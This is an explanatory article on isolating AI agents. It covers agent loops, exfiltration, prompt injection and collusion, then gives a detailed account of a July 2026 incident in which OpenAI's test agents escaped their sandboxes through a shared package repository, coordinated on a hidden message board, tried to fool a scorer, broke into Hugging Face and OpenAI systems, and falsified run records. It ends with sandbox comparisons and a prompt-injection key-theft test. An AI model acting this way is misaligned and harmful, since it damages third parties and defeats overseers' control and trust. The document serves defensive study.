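# Sandboxing AI agents against data theft, context manipulation and collusion, and how one compromised agent can contaminate a network

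## Agents, sandboxes and networks of agents

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Agents write and run code, browse the web, read email and files, and increasingly hand work to one another. To do this, they need access to a computer, usually the internet, and often someone's accounts. A sandbox is a restricted execution environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials an agent can reach. Researchers study how well these limits prevent data theft, tampering with what agents read, and unapproved cooperation between agents. They also study how one misbehaving agent affects a group, because agents that share messages and memory can pass faults to one another.

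### The agent loop

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request and a good deal of other text. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

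*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents much the same loop as an algorithm, slightly simplified here. The harness builds a system prompt *p* = *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*), where *I* describes the agent's identity, *M* is whatever the harness retrieves from long-term memory, *T* and *S* describe the available tools and skills (a skill is a written guide to some kind of task), and *C* is the session history. It then starts a list *L* = [*p*, *u*], where *u* is the user's request. On every round, it computes *x* = LLM(*L*) and appends *x* to *L*. If *x* is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to *L*.

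The list *L* is the agent's context, which is all the text a model reads when it chooses its next action. It holds instructions, messages, tool results and retrieved memory, so the operator's rules sit in the same list as a web page that a tool has just fetched. Vendors do mark some of the difference. In Codex, each item of the initial prompt carries a role, and the roles rank from system (most weight) through developer and user to assistant. The rank indicates how much weight the model should give a text, but it doesn't prevent a low-ranking text from having an effect. Pirch and colleagues made this point about the security advice in agents' own instruction files, which later text can override because only the model applies it. They examined four open-source assistants that run on the user's own machine, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context, where the output of one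 tool can steer the next call.

Errors and planted sentences can also outlast the conversation that introduced them. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness condenses *L* when it grows too long. An error or planted sentence may remain in the condensed version and then enter long-term memory.

The model only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions. It often does so using credentials, which are passwords, keys and other secrets that prove to a service that a request is authorised. Someone who steals a key can generally use it just as well as the harness can. According to Pirch and colleagues, a general-purpose assistant such as OpenClaw needs keys to the language model, logins to the user's accounts, local files and third-party plugins to be useful.

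Sandboxes range in strength from rules on a single process to a separate virtual machine, and they don't necessarily cover everything an agent does. Bolin noted that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user attaches through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect outside tools to a model) have to enforce their own limits.

### A team of four agents

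*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a feature to a large body of code, runs the tests and submits the change for approval. It also describes designs that split work among specialised agents, each with its own tools and permissions. Suppose a software company splits this work among four such agents.

| Agent | Job | Tools | Credentials |
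|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Takes the request from a person, divides the work, reports back | Messages to the other three | None |
| Researcher | Looks up documentation and known bugs | Web browser | None |
| Coder | Writes the change | Command line, package installer, test machine | Key to the code repository |
| Reviewer | Checks the change and approves or rejects it | Read access to the code, test machine | Right to approve a change |

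All four read and write one memory store, where they keep notes for later.

An agent network is a graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges are routes by which one can affect another: messages, shared memory, shared tools or shared credentials. With messages alone, the team is a star. The coordinator sits in the middle with an arrow to and from each of the others, six arrows in all, and whatever the researcher wants to tell the coder has to go through the coordinator. The memory store changes the picture completely. Any agent can now leave a note that any other will read, so an arrow runs from every agent to every other, 4 × 3 = 12 of them. For *n* agents the count goes from 2(*n* − 1) to *n*(*n* − 1), which for a team of twenty means 380 arrows instead of 38. The test machine adds yet another route between the coder and the reviewer, because both of them use it. (An arrow only marks a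 possible route. How often anything harmful travels along it is something one has to measure.)

### Three harms

**The coder sends the repository key outside.** This is exfiltration, which means moving data to a place or party not authorised to have it. Cutting off the coder's egress, the network traffic that leaves its sandbox, is the obvious remedy, but some egress probably stays open because the coder's package installer has to fetch packages from somewhere. A connection that can carry a package request can also carry other data.

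**The researcher's notes alter the coder's instructions.** The researcher might read a web page about a library that includes an instruction, written for AI readers, to install an extra package. It copies the instruction into its notes, where it looks to the coder like part of the job. This is context manipulation, which means changing what an agent reads so that it acts on false facts or unauthorised instructions. Prompt injection is the type that uses instructions hidden in material the agent should only process as data. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large literature on prompt injection. In the early demonstrations, a user typed text that overrode the system's own instructions. In later ones, the text was hidden in tool results, and later still one agent passed it to the next, since agents forward, summarise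 and store what they receive.

False facts can do the same damage without any instructions. A filter that looks for instructions would let through a false claim that the library was renamed last month, because the claim contains none.

Collusion is coordination between agents that their operators did not authorise and that works against the operators' purpose. Suppose a company counts a coding task as done when a reviewer agent approves it. The coder agent's work fails its tests, but the coder leaves a note asking for approval anyway, and the reviewer agrees. Communication between the two agents is not in itself collusion, since the operators want them to talk, and neither is a reviewer overlooking a bug. If the coder had quietly rewritten the tests so that they passed, that would be reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend), which the reviewer is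 there to catch. When the reviewer colludes with the coder, the company loses that check, but the record still shows an approval.

### Planted text and forbidden shortcuts

Each of these harms can begin with an outsider, who only has to plant text where an agent will read it, but it can also begin without one. For example, the coder might paste the key into an outside debugging service because that is the quickest way to find out why a build fails. The agent is then pursuing the task its operators gave it by means they forbade, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

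In a network, a compromised agent is one whose actions now serve an attacker's goal or an unauthorised one, whatever the cause. A misleading note from such an agent affects downstream agents in much the same way whether the agent was misled by planted text or took a shortcut of its own. But the cause matters a lot for defence, because defenders can monitor the inputs through which planted text arrives, whereas an agent may take a shortcut even when every input is clean.

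Jing and colleagues sort failures by the boundary where isolation first breaks, which can be between the agent and its user, its tools, its actions, other agents, or the outside environment. This works well for planted text, but a shortcut may only become visible at the boundary between decision and action, which is rather late. Pirch and colleagues have outside attackers in mind, but their design rule applies more broadly. It treats the model as completely untrusted and requires protections that hold whatever text the model produces. A system that met this rule would guard against both planted text and shortcuts, at least for the actions its protections check.

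### Least privilege, the reference monitor and confinement

Computer security has dealt with untrusted programs for more than fifty years, and three of its ideas come up constantly in work on agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The agents in the table above already follow it to some extent. The researcher, which reads the most dangerous text, holds no keys, and the coder, which holds the repository key, has no browser. This limits the damage from any one mistake, but it can't help much when an agent misuses a privilege it needs, such as the coder's key. The principle is also hard to follow in practice. Pirch and colleagues found only limited management of privileges in the assistants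 they studied, and they warned that people who face constant requests for permission get tired and grant too much.

A rule about privileges needs something to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined, for the US Air Force, how to secure computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account, much like a compromised agent. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the day, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big to meet the last condition.

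By this standard, a system prompt instruction forbidding the coder to reveal keys is not a reference monitor, because later text can override it and nobody knows how to analyse a large language model completely. The harness is a more promising place for one, since the model's tool calls go through it. But the check must be invoked every time, and on Anderson's account, any program that escapes it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same conditions. An MCP tool outside the Codex sandbox would be such a program.

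However, access control doesn't stop a program that is allowed to read some data from passing it to someone who isn't. Lampson (1973) described this as the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a program that belongs to somebody else, and must make sure that the program can't leak the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to detect than bad work, because the customer can inspect the work, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. In the software team, the operator is the customer and the coder is the borrowed program. The coder may leak the data to an outsider or to another agent.

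Lampson listed several ways a program can leak data. It can write to a file its owner can read, send the owner a message, or hide a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that a second program can read the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, one that exists to carry information, and the machine's speed a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all". He classed shared storage separately. Later writers use "covert" more loosely, for any means of communication through a shared resource that nobody designed to carry messages, including some tricks with shared files.

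The team's messages and notes are legitimate channels, and the load on the test machine is a potential covert channel. The operator knows where the legitimate channels are and can read what passes through them, but must find covert channels before closing them. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in even a moderately complex system. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that users share as few mechanisms as possible, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information.

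Lampson's rules for confinement fit a team of agents rather badly. Total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program, would be enough, but he thought it quite impractical. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, but the team deliberately has a memory store. Any untrusted program it calls must be confined too, so confining the coding agent achieves little while it can still send messages to a research agent with an open browser. The caller must also determine everything the program puts into its legitimate channels, which is feasible for a bill but not for research notes, since an operator who knew in advance what the notes should contain would not need the research agent.

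An easier option for covert channels is to limit their capacity and tolerate a small leak. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the secret. At ten bits an hour, a gigabyte of source code would take about 90,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take only 26 hours.

Anderson also discussed networks briefly. Computers in a network tended to accept each other's messages as valid, on the questionable assumption that the sender was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one node might compromise the whole network. Anderson could say only that the size of this problem was unknown and that it should be investigated.

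Proposals for protecting agents differ mainly in where they put the protection. Some put it in the execution environment, giving each agent a stronger sandbox with fewer files, keys and network routes. Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and checks the labels before the data can influence an action or be sent out by one. Other designers restrict the network by limiting which agents can message each other or share memory, and look for ways to cut off a compromised agent. Others use training and testing to try to make the model itself ignore planted instructions and avoid forbidden shortcuts, even when nothing would stop it from taking them.

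## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet and no approved way to talk to the others. The agents got around both limits through a service they all used to install software. The incident began when agents took shortcuts, without any outsider planting an instruction, and it grew because those agents could share what they found.

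Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. For the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. When either report describes what an agent believed or wanted, the evidence is mostly the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted.

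### Separate containers, one package repository

OpenAI put each training or test run in its own container, an isolated set of files and processes on a larger machine. The agent inside had ordinary tools such as a command line and Python, while separate controls limited what the container could reach over the network. Some runs could read web pages through a controlled cache, and others had no internet access.

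Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, instead of letting containers contact public package sites. When a container requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet and kept a copy for later requests. This limited the containers' outbound traffic to one narrow route.

But many containers logged in to the same Artifactory with the same credential. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory doesn't isolate one user's activity from another's, so an agent could notice what other agents were fetching. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against this kind of shared mechanism. Artifactory also had internet access, which the containers lacked, so an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package would have internet access too.

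### From a stray note to an outage

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking anyone who found it to upload the file. Agents had written files there since at least 20 April, but OpenAI lists this note as the first message. On 13 May, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The shared credential already let agents write files, so none of this required a break-in.

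The notes became a message board, which soon carried more than requests for files. By 26 May, agents had made Artifactory fetch pages from the internet for them, partly by using information that others had posted. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw both some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. In a shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

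The next warning came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent software with a known flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool detected unusual scanning of the research network the next day. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

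The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. This time OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. They also switched to a newly built copy of Artifactory, which erased the message board as a side effect.

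The leaders handling the response didn't know about the board or didn't see why it mattered, although the responders on 27 June had already described it. They dealt fairly thoroughly with the Artifactory break-in, but before cyber tests resumed on 7 July, nobody seems to have asked whether agents could still leave each other notes.

### The board comes back

The agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC). By that afternoon they were also writing to each other, now by putting messages in the names of Artifactory folders. They could create these folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so removing the shared credential didn't stop them.

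An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the board that most agents eventually used. It had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could not yield the flag, and it had noticed other agents using the same Artifactory, so it created a folder whose name asked them for ideas. Wijk and colleagues date the start of this board to 23:00 on 8 July, whereas OpenAI puts the first message after the rebuild at 16:01. The two times may refer to different events, since PHASEONE10841 had been creating test folders for about seven hours before it asked for help, and other agents had started a smaller board in the meantime.

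Three hours after the request for help, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the main board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents in the attack were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution.

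In Lampson's terms, the board was shared storage rather than strictly a covert channel. The messages were abbreviated and full of jargon, but most were readable text in a system that OpenAI ran, so OpenAI could have read them at any time.

The agents were meant to have no way of influencing one another, but the board linked every agent to every other, as the software team's memory store did. If all 1,200 agents had been running at once, there would have been about 1.4 million possible routes of influence.

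### One mistaken belief and hundreds of helpers

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so each could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. They didn't simply submit it, because after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

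This mistake gave agents with different tasks the same problem of how to fool the scorer. It also shows that a false claim can do damage on a network without anyone planting it. Agents passed the claim on as established knowledge, and hundreds of them organised their work around it.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent appeared with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger compute budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on everything the board had tried, including the claim about the scorer. The new agent reasoned that the agents needed a way to delegate work, and it became the board's best-documented coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, telling some to try to replace the target software with an easier version and others to find out how the scorer worked. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. When Wijk and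 colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that led back to this coordinator.

Even so, this agent did not control the board. By their estimate, it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from near 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were organising the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping this agent would have removed a lot of direction, but the board and most of the management of agents on it would have continued.

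The agents invented rules as they went along. They marked jobs as owned, asked others to hold off, and announced risky steps so that others could veto them. Sometimes this worked well. When one agent stopped responding and its part of a shared job went missing, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted keys for this and together sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

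It is hard to say how much the agents' coordination achieved. They reached several milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent could have reached, but they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. Some of the coordination may only have distracted them.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the board's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The scorer, for example, only ran after an agent had submitted its work and stopped. An agent near the end of its run could leave behind a script that reported to the board what the scorer did. The script could only benefit other agents, and if it malfunctioned, the agent that left it might fail its task. In another experiment, an agent took down its own target software to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If none did, the agent had almost certainly lost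 its chance of finishing.

Agents volunteered partly because they thought they had little to lose. Many had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and believed the scorer would find this in their records and fail them whatever they did next. They called such agents "poisoned". Some also had little of their budget left. In their reasoning, they weighed how little they had to lose against the value of the information to hundreds of other agents, and several wrote that helping would be altruistic.

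The coordinator also appointed recruiters to find agents that were close to the end of their budgets. One agent promised to sacrifice its target, then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its commitment, saying that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

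The agents still gave weight to their own tasks. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts prepared one for itself but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own result too high for the small benefit. This looks more like a calculation than unconditional loyalty to the group. But the calculation used a false premise, because OpenAI's scorer never examined how an agent had found its flag. The "poisoned" agents had therefore lost nothing, and some of them wrecked runs that could still have scored.

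### How one agent's find became everyone's

The interest in Hugging Face began on the morning of 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there containing records from CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. It asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. About 26 hours later, another agent found user credentials exposed in a public dataset and immediately posted them for everyone.

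OpenAI's report contains several finds that travelled in this way.

| What an agent found | When it became available | What agents in other runs did with it |
|---|---|---|
| A key to a CyberGym application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, with instructions for breaking in | 9 July, 03:32 | Ran code inside the application from 08:30 and later used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face |
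| Hugging Face users' credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | Used them to get a foothold on Hugging Face |
| Credentials from Hugging Face's own servers | 11 July, 05:04 | Obtained further credentials for cloud storage and read protected data |
| Material for forging administrator logins to Artifactory | Left in Artifactory by earlier agents | Regained administrator access on 19 July |

The agents in the last row ran on a different unreleased model from the agents that had left the material behind. They did not need to meet the earlier agents or exchange messages with them. What an agent found could remain in shared storage after its run ended, so ending individual runs was a weak form of containment as long as that storage stayed in place.

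The attack escalated early on 11 July. At 04:38, the agent that had found the user credentials got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of its internal data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. Wijk and colleagues found that the share of agents on the board taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Around 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time.

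About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined, although some may have done so only briefly. These agents had already looked for ways to cheat, found the board and stayed there, so the figure doesn't show how likely a typical agent would be to join an attack if it received an invitation.

Most of the agents weren't following orders, either. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several tags for each. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, only 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as helping peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully, but the gap is large. More agents probably joined because they shared a goal and could see a breakthrough than because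 coordinators recruited them.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Such objections rarely had much effect. In one exchange, the agents rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner because that would have been social engineering, then kept using the computer they had broken into. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

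### What the agents took

By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers that process datasets. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level or host-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They downloaded four private code repositories, a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file, and credentials for databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging system. They also changed one private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but nobody merged or released it.

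Hugging Face reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with its public models, datasets or hosted applications in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, in a reconstruction quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know which. All eleven agents they ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning. Traffic on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents had the credentials and tools to continue. They copied Hugging Face's source code almost a day later, at 00:50 on 13 July.

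The agents also attacked OpenAI's systems. On 13 July they again gained administrator access to Artifactory. On 19 July they took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

### Detection and containment

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with the help of its own AI systems, and locked the agents out on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

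OpenAI received its first useful alert at 12:03 on 19 July, about unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. By that evening, responders had traced the activity to ExploitGym and begun to stop the runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

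The alert that led to the discovery came 68 days after the first note in Artifactory and 22 days after responders had first described the message board and let the run continue. Failure to see what was happening explains only part of the delay. People at OpenAI had seen the board twice, but the information either didn't reach those who could have acted on it or didn't look serious enough when it did.

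OpenAI has since claimed that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the company improved its monitors by studying this incident, so it is harder to know how well they would detect an unfamiliar one.

The containment steps of late July were much broader than those of 5 July:

- In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.
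- They blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and began to rebuild the affected cluster from scratch.
- They initially cut off all egress from the research containers, required each to run in a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel), and later removed Artifactory from that environment altogether.
- By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every run that used the research model's family, and had locked away the models' weights. Six days later it found one more version still in use and shut that down too.
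- On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

These steps removed both the shared service and the agents that had misused it, and a longer redesign of the research environment followed. JFrog also had to repair flaws in Artifactory, and its release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

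### Gaps in the evidence

The outside investigators had six days on site, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions. The scope excluded the board's beginnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI's account is the only source on those matters.

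OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing.

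The volume of material was a bigger problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case its write-up did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, and they warned that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain small tests in which they succeeded.

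These problems affect some figures more than others. To check whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to match them to agents in their set. They could match 99, so the count of roughly 1,200 participants is probably close. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a model's judgement of what counts as taking part, and the findings about motives are even less certain.

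The two reports also disagree in places. For example, OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. Where the reports agree, the confirmation is weaker than it might seem, because both rely on data from OpenAI and OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own report. The best separate check is Hugging Face's reconstruction, which combined recovered logs of the agents' activity with the company's platform records. It can confirm a good deal about what the agents did to Hugging Face, but much less about how they organised themselves on a message board inside OpenAI.

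## The case for stronger isolation of each agent

Designers who favour stronger isolation assume any model will sometimes make a bad decision. A web page may fool it, or it may take a shortcut like the ones OpenAI's agents took in July 2026. These designers want the operating system, the network and the hardware to enforce limits that hold whatever the model decides.

### Limits outside the model

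*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, gives two reasons for stronger isolation: even a perfectly aligned model can do damage if nothing restricts its actions, and an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system blocks the harmful action.

One limit can therefore cover many causes, including some that involve no attacker. One study in Rashidi's survey found that agents took actions that were benign but outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%.

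Limits of this kind are also easier to check than a model's judgement. A firewall rule that blocks every connection but one works the same way no matter how persuasive the text the model reads. But nobody can test a model on every text it might read, and attackers can keep rewording theirs until something works. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, argued that training models to resist or detect prompt injection leads to an arms race that adaptive attackers seem to win every time.

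Designers can't rely on the harness alone either, because it is a program with its own flaws. Older versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run a project's code before the user had said whether they trusted the project. At a hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, entrants demonstrated flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Rashidi, the rules excluded attacks that only made a model produce bad output, so every successful entry had to cross a security boundary.

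### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much they rely on the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program must send it a request, called a system call, to open a file or use the network.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. The host's kernel does all of this, so there is no second operating system to start. The technical blog tianpan.co (2026) reports that containers start in milliseconds and add almost no memory overhead. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a flaw in the shared kernel exposes every container on the machine. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a recently published Linux flaw of this kind to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the machine underneath.

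gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program in user space, outside the host's kernel. One part of it, Sentry, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, while another part, Gofer, deals with requests for files. The documentation of Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on server clusters, explains that an attacker who breaks out of the container reaches only gVisor's kernel. But gVisor still needs the host's kernel for some of its work, so it isolates less than a virtual machine does. It also lacks some system calls, so it can't run every program that an ordinary container can, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025).

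gVisor doesn't have to boot a virtual machine, and its best-documented costs arise while programs run. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% more overhead when reading files in sequence. Those agents spent most of their time waiting 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model to respond, so they hardly noticed. A coder that builds a large program reads far more files and would probably notice more.

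The processor's virtualisation features separate a microVM's kernel from the host. Firecracker is a small program that creates and runs microVMs. It simulates only a few devices that an attacker could target. Kata Containers puts each container in its own lightweight virtual machine and can use Firecracker to run that machine. A microVM still shares the physical processor and memory with others on the same host, which may leave covert channels between them, and it depends on the program that runs it.

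Secondary sources give fairly consistent start-up times. The newsletter writer manveerc, in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, reports about 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, with about 5 megabytes of extra memory per machine. Northflank, a hosting company, reports 100 to 200 milliseconds for Firecracker and 150 to 300 for Kata. A thousand Firecracker machines would therefore need about 5 gigabytes of extra memory, plus whatever each guest's kernel and programs use.

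| Sandbox | What it separates | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, processes, network view | The whole kernel | Start-up in milliseconds, almost no extra memory |
| gVisor | The above, plus most system calls | The kernel, for some requests | Slower file access, some programs don't run |
| MicroVM | The above, plus the kernel | Hardware and the program that runs the microVM | Start-up of 100 to 300 ms, memory for a second kernel |

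This overhead is small for an agent that works for an hour, but not for one that starts a new sandbox for every command. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds, less than half the time Firecracker needs to boot. Sandlock is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions already built into Linux, so it keeps the shared kernel.

People may also turn off a sandbox that stops their agent from working. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 tests of what an agent could do inside them. Two passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12, but one of the top two was the paper's own, and some of the others serve different purposes.

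None of these isolation measures stops an agent from passing on bad text through a channel that its operators provide. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and connected them through a shared chat server. The server also ran in its own sandbox, but one agent could still send a misleading message to the other two.

### Two attacks on two kinds of protection

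A microVM gives an agent its own kernel but doesn't control where the agent's network traffic goes. Eitan Geiger of the software company Red Hat demonstrated this in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (July 2026) by running the same coding agent in three set-ups. The first was a Kata microVM with no filter on outgoing traffic. The second was an ordinary container with NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts files and system calls and sends outgoing traffic through a proxy, a go-between that can refuse connections. The third put OpenShell inside a microVM.

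One attack simulated a prompt injection hidden in a proposed code change. The hidden text contained instructions for the agent to send its environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, to another server. These variables included API keys, which give access to outside services.

The other attack used a nine-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program alter the kernel's cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read. Containers started from the same image share these cached copies. Geiger altered a harmless marker file from inside the sandbox, then started a fresh container from the same image to see whether the change appeared there.

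| Set-up | Stealing environment variables | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Succeeded | Failed |
| OpenShell only | Failed | Succeeded |
| Both | Failed | Failed |

The microVM passed the stolen data along as ordinary traffic. OpenShell's proxy blocked the connection because the destination wasn't on its list of allowed destinations, but its protections all assume that the kernel works correctly. The proxy also shared a kernel with the agent it was meant to restrict, so Geiger warned that a similar attack might corrupt the proxy.

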